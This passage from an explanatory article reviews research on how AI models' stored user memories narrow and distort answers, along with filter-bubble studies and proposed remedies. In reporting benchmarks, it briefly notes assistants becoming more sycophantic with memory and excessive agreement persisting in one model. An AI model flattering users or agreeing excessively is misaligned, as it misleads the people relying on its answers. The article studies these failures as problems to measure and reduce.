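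The prompt also instructs the model to act as the user's friend and, where relevant, to use memory to make the reply "personalized and engaging". In the budgeting example, the memory text ends with instructions not to violate any of the user's preferences and to explain how the answer avoids doing so. A model that mentions the user's hobbies in reply to that prompt is therefore partly following instructions.

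*OP-Bench* switches memory on and off, so it shows that memory, together with these instructions, causes the faults. It cannot show whether the cause is what the systems store, how they retrieve it or how they word it, because the four systems differ in all three.

### Retrieval that always returns something

Retrieval by similarity ranks the stored items $m$ against the request $q$ and takes the top $k$:

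$$R(\mathcal{M}, q) = \underset{m \in \mathcal{M}}{\text{top-}k}\; \cos(\mathbf{e}_m, \mathbf{e}_q)$$

Some stored item always ranks first, however poor the match. Without a minimum similarity threshold, a system set to retrieve five items will retrieve five for a question about a tax return, even if its memory contains only recipes.

Hu and colleagues measured the similarity between questions and retrieved memories. For questions wholly outside the user's interests, the systems still returned many items, most with low similarity, partly because the test was set to retrieve five items per question. The budgeting question, for example, came with notes about adoption, family trips to the beach and a liking for purple.

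Requiring a minimum similarity would remove many of these notes, but it would not help with bait questions, which only seem related to the user. In one, a basketball player asks how a friend who pulled a muscle while jogging can recover quickly. Bait questions were highly similar to the memories retrieved for them, averaging around 80% similarity with MemU.

Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, tested whether a preference's similarity to a request can show when the preference applies. Their example is a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to fall asleep to. The request and the preference are both about music, but following the preference would keep the user awake. In their test, the model should ignore some preferences, let others support the answer and let others dominate it. Classifying by similarity alone was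 right for 36% of preferences overall and 30% of those the model should ignore, while guessing randomly among the three categories would be right for 33%.

*Beyond Similarity* (2026) argues that personal agents often have no reliable way to reject a memory that is close in meaning but wrong for the situation. In its tests, the sycophantic failure rate was 19.3% without memory and roughly 37.5% to 44.9% with it.

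Researchers have directly observed assistants retrieving irrelevant notes. The best evidence that selection reduces variety comes from Tan and colleagues, who found that a few unedited past chats narrowed answers, while the whole history did not on average. This was an intervention, but it changed the amount of text as well as the selection.

### More weight on memory than on the request

Poor retrieval would do less harm if models ignored irrelevant memories. When Feng and colleagues told four models to judge whether a preference applied, the models correctly chose to ignore irrelevant preferences in 6% to 38% of cases, compared with 86% for people. When the models wrote full answers, one of the most common errors was close to narrowing, in that they offered only suggestions that fitted the preference when general ones would also have suited the user.

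Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, but their results only partly support this. When writing answers, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, correctly ignored the preference in 38% of cases, compared with 2% to 8% for the larger ones. In the multiple-choice version, however, the same model did worst, at 6%.

Hu and colleagues looked for an explanation inside one model, Qwen3-8B. Language models combine information from different parts of a text through attention. In each attention head, one of many small units that do this, a token $t$ receives

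$$\mathbf{o}_t = \sum_i \alpha_{ti}\mathbf{v}_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_{ti} = 1$$

where $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the information on offer from token $i$ and $\alpha_{ti}$ is the attention weight. After an adjustment for length, memory received on average more than twice as much attention as the user's request.

Attention weights show where a model takes information from, but not how much that information changes the answer. A large weight on a small $\mathbf{v}_i$ adds little, and later layers can cancel what it adds. Tokens also absorb information from the text before them. In this prompt the request comes after the memory, so attention to the request may carry some of the memory's influence, and the ratio could understate that influence as well as overstate it. Every task in *OP-Bench* penalises overuse, so the ratio might be just as high where using memory is right. The finding is a correlation,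 and researchers would have to change the attention and check the answers to prove a cause.

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, did make such a change, though without user memory. They gave GPT-2 XL and four Llama models simple prompts to complete, such as "Greece is located on the continent of", with other text placed before them. Every word in that text became more likely to be chosen as the next word, even when the text was a single random word such as "Promotion". The words typically started with a probability between 0.001% and 0.1%, which could rise by a factor of 10 to 100, so a word that started at 0.1% could reach about 10%. When the researchers switched off the 3% to 10% of attention heads they had linked to the effect, it largely disappeared, and the models answered much as they did without the added text.

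This is good causal evidence that models are more likely to produce words that have just appeared in their context, although the models tested were small by current standards and only completed short sentences. The effect is also limited to words in the context. It could help explain why an assistant with a note about Pat Metheny keeps naming him, but a note about Italian food does not contain the word "lasagne", so to suggest it the model must also associate the dish with Italian food.

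Feng and colleagues report one case in which a user asked for Valentine's Day gifts for a moody cat. The user's stored preference described a lively home with small reunions. Words such as "reunion" and "lively" had almost no chance of appearing in the answer without this memory and a much higher chance with it. Adding the memory tests its effect directly, but this is a single example, and the researchers picked the words by hand.

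### When history overrides facts

An assistant's notes about a user can make its answers less accurate as well as less varied. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Personalization Misleads* with *PFQABench*, a set of 500 questions that require a user's history and 500 factual questions that do not. They chose factual questions on subjects similar to the user's past chats, where confusion was most likely. With the user's history or a summary of it in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 8.8% to 17.6% of the factual questions correctly, depending on the personalisation method.

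The prompts are partly responsible here too, because they all instructed the model to base its answer on the chat history or the summary, which is a poor instruction for a question about general knowledge. But three models gave fewer correct answers as the researchers added more of the history, so the history itself also has an effect.

Sun and colleagues attribute the errors to overlap inside the model. At each layer, a model represents the text as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. If $h(x)$ is the hidden state for a question and $h(x,u)$ is the state with the user's history added, personalisation shifts it by

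$$v_u = h(x,u) - h(x)$$

They propose that this shift runs partly along the directions the model uses for facts, and so disturbs them. As evidence, they show that wrong personalised answers differ more from the unpersonalised answers than correct ones do ($p < 0.001$). But they calculated this from the words of the answers, and a wrong answer naturally differs more from a right answer than another right answer does, whatever caused the error.

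When a detector flagged a likely error, they subtracted $v_u$ at one late layer. With a profile summary, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's factual accuracy from 17.2% to 80.8% but lowered its accuracy on personal questions from 47.2% to 37.6%. The history clearly causes many of the errors. However, subtracting $v_u$ from $h(x,u)$ gives back $h(x)$, so this effectively switches the history off at that layer and would work whether or not the representations overlap.

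A gentler correction better tests whether overlapping representations explain the interference. It shifts the model's hidden state along an average direction from personal answers to factual ones. This raised factual accuracy by only 0.4 to 5.6 percentage points in 11 of 12 combinations of model and method, and by 22.4 points in the other. Interventions therefore provide good evidence that a user's history interferes with facts, but the evidence that overlapping representations explain this is still largely correlational.

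### Past answers as the next memories

An assistant's memory may include its own replies. The budgeting prompt, for instance, contains several of Melanie's replies. If a model imitates them, one narrow answer could lead to another.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied such imitation in three agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks). One answers questions about hospital records by writing code, one plans routes for a self-driving car, and one identifies attacks on a network. Each retrieves similar past tasks and its solutions to them as examples to follow. The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the new solution resembled the old one, a pattern the researchers call experience-following.

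This link is a correlation, and similar tasks often need similar solutions. To test whether stored solutions affect new ones, the researchers varied what the agents could add to memory. The driving agent succeeded in 40.5% of cases with a fixed set of correct examples, 32.5% when it stored everything it did, and 50.9% when it stored only solutions close to the correct route. The three conditions ranked the same way for the hospital agent, but storing everything did little harm to the network agent's performance.

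The researchers also let the driving agent retrieve the same past tasks but replaced its solutions with correct ones. Performance improved at once, and when the agent stored everything, the improvement grew as it worked through more tasks. Adding random errors to the initial memory made performance drop within 500 tasks. These interventions show that mistakes in memory spread to later work.

For assistants, the same loop is only a hypothesis. Tan and colleagues used fixed histories, so none of the answers in their test became memories. In practice, an assistant might suggest lasagne for the six guests. If the host cooks it and reports that everyone liked it, the next request for a dinner idea could retrieve both the old note about Italian food and a new one about the lasagne. If the host complains that it was too heavy, the assistant might move away from similar dishes.

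Filtering out poor results helped the agents, but it might not prevent this. The agents' tasks had correct answers, so a bad example was one with a mistake in it. In the July 2026 version of their study, Xiong and colleagues add that some solutions that look correct are of little use as examples, or even misleading. A successful lasagne would pass any quality check and stay in memory.

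## Whether narrower answers narrow people

The experiments by Tan and colleagues support only the claim that memory narrows the answers an assistant gives. Critics of personalisation usually also believe that people who see less variety come to choose or think more narrowly, and that society becomes more divided as a result. Neither follows automatically from narrower answers. The dinner host can read ten suggestions for Italian dishes and still cook a tagine, and two people can listen to entirely different podcasts without disliking each other.

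Most of the experiments on people used recommender systems, so their results carry over to assistants only in part.

### How narrowing could build up

One narrow answer probably has little effect on anyone. The larger worry is the feedback loop between an assistant's suggestions and what the user does with them.

Suppose an assistant keeps a record of what the host cooks. At first 60% of the recorded dinners are Italian, which matches the host's real taste. The assistant exaggerates this preference somewhat. If $p$ is the Italian share of recorded dinners, the Italian share of its suggestions is

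$$s = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

With $p = 0.6$, this gives $0.36/0.52$, or 69%. The host cooks whatever the assistant suggests. At the end of the month, the assistant averages the old share and the new one, so $p$ becomes $(0.60 + 0.69)/2$, or about 0.65, and 77% of the second month's suggestions are Italian. The table compares this host with two others.

| Month | Assistant exaggerates, host follows every suggestion | Assistant exaggerates, host follows half | Assistant matches the record |
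|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% | 60% |
| 2 | 77% | 73% | 60% |
| 3 | 85% | 77% | 60% |
| 4 | 93% | 80% | 60% |
| 5 | 97% | 82% | 60% |
| 6 | 99% | 84% | 60% |
| Long run | 100% | 90% | 60% |

The host in the middle column picks half of the dinners independently, 60% of them Italian, and tells the assistant about them, which is enough to stop the loop at 90%. In the last column nothing narrows on average, because the assistant suggests Italian food exactly as often as the record warrants. The loop depends on how much the assistant exaggerates and how much of its record consists of its own past suggestions. The numbers are invented, and a milder exaggeration would slow the loop.

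None of the three hosts has changed their taste. The first ends up eating nothing but Italian food while still liking it only 60% of the time, so a narrower diet does not prove that a person's taste has narrowed.

Tang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, built a fuller model of the loop for recommender systems. It describes each item by its category and each user by a list of interests. The score $x_j$ measures how well item $j$ matches the user's interests, from $-1$ for the opposite of what they like to 1 for a perfect match. The system recommends item $j$ with probability

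$$P(j) = \frac{e^{\alpha x_j}}{\sum_k e^{\alpha x_k}}$$

When $\alpha$ is zero, the recommendations are random, and as $\alpha$ grows, the best matches take over. The user then likes or dislikes the item. Leaving aside a term for users who are generally lenient or harsh, the probability of liking it is

$$P(\text{like}) = \frac{(1+x_j)^\beta}{(1+x_j)^\beta + (1-x_j)^\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what fits existing preferences. A user has a 75% chance of liking an item with a score of 0.5 when $\beta$ is 1, and a 99.6% chance when $\beta$ is 5. Each like moves the user's interests a little towards the item's category, and each dislike moves them away from it. The model can also mix in the interests of a user's friends.

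Tang and colleagues took starting interests from the ratings of 7,375 users of Ciao and 22,164 users of Epinions, two product-review sites, and simulated everything after that. On Ciao, the variety of recommended categories fell over time at every level of personalisation they report, while the recommendations matched users' interests more and more closely. Stronger personalisation and stronger confirmation bias both made the recommendations less varied.

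Tang and colleagues write that such narrowing "will inevitably occur", but this follows largely from their model's assumptions. The model uses the same list of interests for what the system knows about a user and what the user actually likes, so it cannot represent a user whose record narrows while their taste stays the same. It also assumes that users never get bored and never find anything outside the recommendations. In the case covered by the proof, with no leniency and no influence from friends, $\alpha$ drops out of the equation for users' interests, so the drift would happen with any amount of personalisation. It comes from confirmation bias and the number of items in each category. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the model simplifies real behaviour and that its conclusions still need to be checked on working recommenders.

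### What people watch and listen to

An early test on real users came from MovieLens, a site where people rate films and get recommendations. In *Exploring the Filter Bubble*, Nguyen, Hui and colleagues (2014) used the tags that users had attached to films to measure how similar the films were. They compared the start and end of users' rating histories, and users who took the site's recommendations with those who did not. The recommended films became slightly less varied over time. However, the narrowing was weaker among users who watched what the site recommended, and these users also gave higher ratings. GroupLens, the research group behind the site, called this surprising in its post *Taking Recommendations Improves Consumption Diversity*. But users chose whether to follow recommendations, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Perhaps people with broad tastes are more willing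 to try a suggestion.

A randomised experiment on Spotify avoids this problem. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, studied 852,937 paying users who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, all saw a shelf of ten podcasts to try. One group got the podcasts most popular among people of their age group, gender and country. The other got podcasts chosen by a model that also used each person's music history.

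The more personal shelf raised the number of podcasts played per user by 28.90%. Among people who played at least one, the entropy of podcast categories was 11.51% lower. Category entropy is the same kind of measure as class entropy, applied to people's choices instead of an assistant's answers.

The second figure compares a larger group of listeners with a smaller and possibly different one, because the personal shelf led 36.33% more people to play a podcast at all. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened either way, and still found a fall in variety. They had to guess who these people were from age, gender and account age. When they counted everybody, average entropy rose by 21.16%, because people who play nothing have an entropy of zero, and even a narrow selection adds to what they would otherwise have heard.

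The experiment also had no feedback loop. Spotify chose the suggestions in advance and hid the shelf once a user had played or followed a podcast, so the study measured the effect of one set of suggestions.

Holtz and colleagues looked for signs that the personalised shelf changed what people wanted. Entropy was 17.70% lower on the home page, where the shelf appeared, and 3.31% lower for podcasts that people started elsewhere in the app, such as from search or their own library. They take this smaller drop as a sign that recommendations can affect preferences. A simpler explanation is that listeners went back to a show they had first found on the shelf. The effects shrank quickly after the two-week experiment and in some cases disappeared, which is also evidence against a lasting change in taste. But Spotify gave everyone the personalised shelf in late May, so the two groups were treated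 the same from then on.

### What people think

Two large studies of recommender systems tested whether a narrower range of content changes political attitudes, which is the filter-bubble effect that worries people most.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, began by measuring how one-sided Facebook is. In the summer of 2020, the median American adult user got 50.4% of the posts they saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from those with the opposite leaning. About a fifth of users (20.6%) got more than three quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. Most of this material had nothing to do with politics, and news made up 6.7% of what the median user saw.

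The researchers then ranked like-minded sources lower for a random half of the 23,377 participants for three months around the presidential election. On a typical day, people with an unchanged feed saw 267 posts, including 143 from like-minded sources. People with the altered feed saw 255 posts, including 92 from like-minded sources. Posts from the other side replaced some of the like-minded posts, but posts from sources with no clear leaning replaced more.

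The study found no detectable change in any of eight measures of attitudes, including dislike of the other party, how extreme people's views were, and belief in false claims. It was large enough to rule out effects as small as 0.12 standard deviations. Employees of Meta, Facebook's owner, took part in the research, but the academics had the final say on the analysis and the text.

This is strong evidence that three months of a more mixed feed does little to change political attitudes, but weaker evidence about how people formed them, because many participants had used Facebook for years. For ethical reasons, the researchers made feeds less one-sided rather than more, and they point out that the opposite change might have a larger effect.

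In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) made recommendations more one-sided. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants saw a first video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each from a menu of four. Three of the four videos on each menu took the same side as the previous video in the slanted version, compared with two in the balanced version.

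The slanted menus changed what people watched but hardly changed their attitudes. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than with balanced menus, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. The only two significant effects on attitudes were in the third experiment, where conservatives and one group of moderates became more conservative by 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so they would probably have detected anything much larger. In the fourth experiment, some participants watched increasingly extreme videos, and their attitudes did not shift substantially either.

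Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, much longer than the median of 101 seconds that Liu and colleagues found in comparable persuasion experiments, but very short compared with years of use.

For recommenders, then, the evidence supports the part of the second claim about consumption. People who are shown a narrower range of items consume a narrower range, at least while the restriction lasts. The part about thinking has much less support.

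### Searching with an assistant

Unlike feeds, assistants respond to requests that users write, and the wording can already favour one side. In two experiments, *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) compared ordinary web search with a GPT-4 assistant that had no memory of its users.

In the first experiment, 115 people researched one of three disputed questions, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care, and wrote a short essay. Some used a web search that returned a list of articles. Others asked the assistant, which answered from the same balanced set of 47 documents. The researchers sorted every query by whether it agreed with the person's existing view, and subtracted the share of opposing queries from the share of agreeing ones. The difference was 1.5% with web search and 15.0% to 16.2% with the assistant. People made only three or four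 queries each, so the difference with the assistant amounts to about half a query per person.

The one-sided questions had little effect on what people concluded. Essays leaned towards the writer's existing view by about 35% in every group, and stated attitudes did not change. But the assistant's users showed more bias when judging two new articles on the subject. On a five-point scale, they agreed with the article that supported their view 1.8 to 1.9 points more than with the one that opposed it, compared with 0.8 points more after web search. Each group had 40 people or fewer and rated the articles only once, so this result needs to be replicated in a larger study.

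The second experiment came closer to over-personalisation. Sharma and colleagues asked people for their opinion and then gave some of them an assistant that argued for it. These 73 people asked much more one-sided questions than people with a neutral assistant (a difference of 42.9%, compared with 15.6%). Their attitudes also moved 0.27 points on a six-point scale further in the direction they already leaned, while the neutral group's did not move. The difference in attitude change just missed the usual threshold for significance ($p = 0.053$). The neutral group also came from the first experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to the two assistants.

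Memory could produce a similar situation if an assistant stored a user's opinion and repeated it back, though an assistant with memory need not do this. Sharma and colleagues also slanted their assistant much more strongly than a stray stored note would. They limited it to documents that agreed with the user or were neutral, and instructed it to take the user's side.

Evidence on people who use an assistant's memory in daily life is scarcer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected memory profiles from real users to predict how people want an assistant to use their memories. Participants spent 30 minutes on the task, which is enough to record a preference but not to observe a change in the person. To test for such a change, researchers would have to switch memory on or off at random for several months, then look at what people choose without the assistant.

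### The case against the bubble

A sceptic could accept all these results and still conclude that the filter bubble mostly reflects people's own tastes. The Facebook study supports this view, because participants who saw fewer posts from like-minded sources became more likely to react to those that remained. In the YouTube experiments, liberals and conservatives chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 percentage points more often than they would have by picking at random, whether the menu was slanted or balanced. People also have friends, newspapers and other apps, so one narrow source may matter little.

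Falling variety may even be a sign that a system works, as when it learns that someone likes westerns. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, argue that counts of categories cannot separate this from confinement, and propose comparing two kinds of user. One kind explores and the other relies on the recommendations. If $D_t$ and $D'_t$ are the total numbers of categories the system shows the two groups in round $t$, the escape potential over $T$ rounds is

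$$\text{BEP} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{D_t}{D'_t}$$

A value near 1 means that exploring has almost no effect on what a user is shown, which is a better definition of a bubble than low variety. In one test with simulated film viewers, changing the viewers' behaviour affected variety more than changing the algorithm did. But the viewers were language models instructed to explore or not to, so the test shows what exploring can achieve but not how many people would do it.

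Some people are tired of seeing the same things but don't know how to find anything else. For *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, Xie and Qi (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of the Chinese apps Xiaohongshu and Douyin. All of them found their feeds repetitive, and nine had wanted something different without being able to say what. Four had opened the search bar and given up. The sample is tiny, the participants were all aged 21 to 32, and the researchers work for Xiaohongshu, but the findings weaken the argument that a narrow feed is simply what its user wants.

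The sceptical case also rests almost entirely on studies of feeds. In the YouTube experiments, even the most slanted menu of four videos included one from the opposing side, so participants could always choose it. An assistant that recommends a single musician for a diplomatic event shows the user no alternative.

Two results suggest that this difference matters. Liu and colleagues also randomly assigned politically moderate participants to a liberal or a conservative first video. In each of the first three experiments, this video's estimated effect was two or even three times the smallest menu effect they could have reliably detected. People were more affected by a video they had to start with than by the slant of a menu they could choose from, and a single answer is more like the first video. In Sharma and colleagues' second experiment, people noticed when an assistant argued against them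 but did not rate the one that agreed with them as significantly more biased than the neutral one, and a user who sees no bias has little reason to ask for a second answer.

Politics may be a poor guide to assistants for another reason. Most American adults have heard the arguments about gun control many times, but someone who asks an assistant for ways to earn extra money may have no settled opinion. Liu and colleagues allow that effects could be larger on less prominent issues. But that person may also look elsewhere before acting. The weak results for feeds leave open whether assistants narrow people.

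### Less variety for each person, more between people

The third claim, about society, is partly about whether people become more different from one another. Entropy can separate such differences from the variety each person gets. If $Y$ is an answer and $U$ is the user who receives it, then

$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid U) + I(Y;U)$$

$H(Y)$ is the entropy of all answers pooled together. $H(Y \mid U)$, which Tan and colleagues measured, is the entropy of the answers one user could get, averaged over users. $I(Y;U)$ measures how much the answers depend on who is asking.

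Suppose four people ask an assistant without memory what to cook, and it is equally likely to suggest a tagine or tacos to each of them. Each person's answers have an entropy of 1 bit, and so do the pooled answers, because the odds are the same whoever asks. With memory, the assistant always suggests lasagne to one person, curry to another, a tagine to the third and tacos to the fourth. Each person's entropy falls to zero, while the pooled entropy doubles to 2 bits.

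Everyone who asks a model without memory draws on the same few answers, so such a model is not a neutral baseline for measuring variety. Switching memory off would give each user a wider range of answers but could reduce the variety across users as a group.

In the Spotify experiment, each listener's podcasts became less varied, while the differences between listeners grew by 5.96%. Holtz and colleagues compare listeners by the share of their listening in each category, and the measure rises as people move away from the average mix. They call the combined pattern "Balkanization".

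Other recommenders have had the opposite effect. Holtz and colleagues describe a 2019 field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar in which recommendations left each person's variety unchanged or raised it, but lowered variety overall. Suppose four people each use a different product, A, B, C or D. If a recommender persuades all of them to use A and B, each person now uses two products instead of one, but the group uses only two instead of four. The two experiments' results may differ partly because Holtz and colleagues looked at categories of podcast, while Lee and Hosanagar looked at sales of individual products. The experiments also used different algorithms.

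The amount of personalisation may also matter. In Tang and colleagues' simulations of recommender systems, users at first became more alike as personalisation increased, because the system steered them towards a few dominant interests. As personalisation increased further, they became less alike again, because each user moved towards a more specific interest. These users were simulated, but the result is a reason not to assume that more personalisation always makes people more different.

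*The Basic B\*\*\* Effect* (2025) measured both kinds of variety using language models as agents, which chose which of two Facebook pages a described person would rather follow. Using these agents made people's choices less varied and less distinctive. A personalised agent's choices were much less varied when it made them one after another than in a batch, which fits a feedback loop if each choice informs the next. The agents chose on people's behalf, so the study does not show that the people changed. It does suggest that personalised answers can differ more between users than a generic model's answers do, and still be more alike than what the users would have picked themselves.

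People can also become more different without becoming hostile, as when one listens only to true crime and another only to comedy. According to an expert comment published by Science Media Centre Spain on an experiment with the feed of the social network X during the 2024 US election, changing how much people see of each political side often does little, while changing how much animosity they see has a measurable effect. If that holds for assistants, a narrow range of recipes or musicians would be unlikely to cause social division, and an assistant that keeps repeating a remembered grievance would be a more plausible cause.

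## Making answers lean less on memory

Switching memory off would remove its influence on answers, but users would have to repeat themselves. Developers can instead keep the memory and limit how much it shapes each answer. They can instruct the model to ignore irrelevant memories, have it check memories before answering, compress or sort the notes, or train it to follow a set level of reliance on memory. Researchers have tested all of these methods on assistants, not on recommender systems.

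Most of the tests count visible faults, such as misplaced personal details, so a remedy can do well without widening the range of answers. For example, an assistant could become less intrusive by dropping the phrase "since you love Italian food" and still suggest lasagne.

### Telling the model to ignore irrelevant memories

The easiest remedy is to add a few sentences to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. Hannoon and colleagues compared several such additions on seven models with PersistBench, a set of requests paired with lists of memories. In 200 cases, memories from unrelated areas of life should not affect the answer. In another 100, at least one memory is relevant and should affect it. The table gives average failure rates.

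| Instruction about memory | Unrelated memories affect the answer | Helpful memory not used properly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| Use memories in most answers | 74% | 19% |
| Ignore memories unless clearly necessary | 28.1% | 31.6% |
| Safety rules based on the test's scoring criteria | 42.6% | 22.0% |
| Instructions optimised automatically with a judge's feedback | 56.2% | 19.4% |

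The strict instruction halved the leakage from unrelated memories, but the models also missed more of the helpful ones. Both changes were largest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose leakage fell from 64% to 4% while its failures to use a helpful memory rose from 0% to 47%. The leakage rates are high partly because each model answered three times and a single bad answer counted as a failure.

A milder instruction did worse in tests by Feng and colleagues. In RPEval, their test of how models use preferences, they reminded models to judge whether each preference applied. When a case had several preferences, the answers handled all of them correctly only 1.3% of the time, with or without the reminder. On failures collected from a commercial assistant, the reminder lowered this rate from 48.2% to 12.6%. Telling a model to consider each preference may draw more attention to it, but the experiment does not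 test this.

Neither study measured how varied the answers were. Tan and colleagues did, and found that an instruction to give unique answers had little effect by itself.

### Checking memories before answering

Instead of relying on a general instruction, a developer can add a separate step that removes irrelevant memories before the model answers. The first version of the *OP-Bench* paper, from January 2026, proposed a filter of this kind, called Self-ReCheck. For each retrieved memory $m_i$, a language model $f_\theta$ decides whether it would actually help to answer the request $q$. The assistant receives only the memories that pass:

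$$\mathcal{M}' = \{m_i \in \mathcal{M} \mid f_\theta(q, m_i) = 1\}$$

Hu and colleagues tested Self-ReCheck on one model, Qwen3-8B, with five memory systems. The filter raised the overall score by 29% on average. Without it, the five systems averaged about 39 points out of 100, so a 29% gain brings them to about 50. The model scored 74 with no memory at all, so the filter recovered about a third of the points lost by adding memory. It also improved performance on questions about the user's past by 3% and brought the model's attention to memory closer to its attention to the request.

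The current version of the paper drops Self-ReCheck and tests five existing methods instead. Three filter the memories and two compress them. The first filtering method has the model remove whatever is irrelevant from the retrieved text. The second has it write an answer, criticise its own use of the memories in two sentences, and rewrite the answer. The third gives it worked examples of good filtering. In one example, a user going through an adoption has heard that over 95% of LGBTQ+ adoption applications succeed in every country, and asks if this is true. The notes describe the user's adoption plans but contain no statistics, so the correct output is that nothing in them is relevant.

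These five methods raised the overall score by up to 20.0% and lowered recall of the user's past by up to 8.5%. The two versions tested different methods, so their figures don't contradict each other, but the later results make it look less likely that a method can raise the score without reducing recall. Only the repetition part of the overall score measures variety, so these gains don't show how much variety the methods restored.

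Feng and colleagues designed a more elaborate check, RP-Reasoner, around how people phrase requests. A user who wants a preference applied will often say so, and the absence of such a hint is evidence that they don't. RP-Reasoner first lists several things the user might want, called intents. It then estimates the probability of each intent $i$ from the request $q$ and the memory $m$:

$$P(i \mid q, m) \propto P_{\text{user}}(q \mid i, m)\, P(i \mid m)$$

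The first factor is the probability that a user with this intent would have written this request. A language model can't calculate it directly, so RP-Reasoner has the model write an ideal request for each intent and compare it with the real one. The second factor is how plausible the intent is given only what is known about the user. The system ranks the intents on both factors and picks the one with the lowest sum of ranks:

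$$i^* = \arg\min_i \left(\text{rank}_{\text{request}}(i) + \text{rank}_{\text{memory}}(i)\right)$$

Suppose the host planning dinner for six might want dishes from any cuisine, a mixture with some Italian dishes, or only Italian dishes. The request fits "any cuisine" best, then the mixture, then "only Italian", because a host who wanted only Italian food would probably have said so. The stored love of Italian food fits the mixture best, then "only Italian", then "any cuisine". Adding each option's two ranks gives 4 for any cuisine, 3 for the mixture and 5 for only Italian, so the assistant offers the mixture, which has the lowest total. When Feng and colleagues removed one factor at a time, models using only the request factor were too reluctant to use preferences, and models using only the memory factor were too ready to use them.

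In the RPEval cases with several preferences, RP-Reasoner handled every preference correctly 24.0% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the best of the simpler methods. The average severity of errors, on a scale from 0 to 5, fell from 3.5 to 2.5. Among the cases the commercial assistant had failed, the share that were fully correct rose from 48.2% to 73.4%. According to the abstract, RP-Reasoner solves nearly 80% of these cases, but almost half of them were fully correct with no remedy.

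RP-Reasoner also reduced the error closest to narrowing, in which an answer needlessly offers only suggestions that fit a preference. However, GPT-4.1 judged each answer separately, so the test does not measure how many different options users would get. The method also needs more computation than a filter, because the model has to write and compare an imagined request for every intent.

### Fewer personal references, few recovered options

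Wang and colleagues did count the options. They had five models reason about whether the user's profile and retrieved memories were needed before writing the answer. The table shows the effect of this self-reflection. The first score runs from 0 to 100, where 100 means an answer contains no irrelevant personal details. Useful-item recall is again the share of suitable options an answer covers.

| Model | Avoiding irrelevant details | Useful-item recall | Recall without personalisation | Lost recall recovered |
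|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 96.5 → 100.0 | 39.1% → 45.4% | 86.5% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6 → 91.0 | 30.6% → 38.9% | 83.0% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 51.7 → 96.5 | 36.6% → 42.1% | 84.1% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.1 → 85.5 | 46.9% → 53.1% | 77.8% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.5 → 81.0 | 22.1% → 36.3% | 71.3% | 29% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 went from filling its answers with irrelevant details to including very few, but it recovered only about a sixth of the lost options. Excessive agreement also persisted. GPT-5.4-mini's score for resisting it rose from 20.3 to 48.0, still well below its score of 99.5 without personalisation.

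The last column may understate the recovery, because Wang and colleagues' baseline without personalisation may be too high. If the real loss was closer to the 18 points in their worked cases, a gain of six points would recover a third of it. All five gains are modest, and they don't depend on that baseline.

Wang and colleagues conclude that personalisation changes which answers a model considers, as well as which details it mentions, but they did not test this explanation. A simpler one is that the profile is often relevant. A person's age, income and health affect how they might earn extra money, so a model that checks whether the profile is needed can reasonably decide that it is, and then narrow the answer as before.

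Any check for relevance would have the same weakness. The note about Italian food is relevant to a dinner, so a filter would keep it. The model can hide a personal reference by leaving it out, but to restore a lost option it has to come up with a dish that the note has made less likely. A better check would therefore cover how much a memory should limit the answer, as RP-Reasoner's middle option does by letting a preference support an answer without dominating it.

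### Compressing and sorting the notes

A developer can also keep all the relevant memories but change how the model receives them. Hu and colleagues tested two compression methods that rewrite the retrieved memories for each request. ComoRAG produces up to five key findings, and MARAG produces a list of short notes that each make sense on their own.

Compressing memories removes clutter, but it might not make answers less narrow. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, mem0, which stores short extracted facts, reduced variety the most, though rewriting memories as facts may not be the cause. A note condensed for a question about dinner would presumably keep the user's love of Italian food and drop the surrounding details.

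Hannoon and colleagues had a language model sort memories by area of life, placing each one under one of eleven headings, such as health, finance or employment. In a more flexible format, the model could add up to two headings of its own, such as family. A third format divided each heading into smaller groups.

The flexible format worked best, lowering average leakage from 56.2% to about 47%. The fixed headings lowered it by 5.7 percentage points and the smaller groups by 4.2. The flexible format also slightly reduced failures to use a helpful memory, from 23.3% to 20.7%. The strict instruction cut leakage by about three times as much as the flexible format, but it made those failures more common. Combining the two brought leakage to 25.4%, slightly lower than with the instruction alone.

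Sorting also compares well with using only memories that meet a minimum similarity to the request. At a threshold of 0.50, that filter cut leakage to 24.4%, but the models failed to use helpful memories in 71.3% of cases. Sorting the memories for all 500 test cases cost only $0.35 to $6.11, depending on the model, and a new memory just has to be placed under the right heading.

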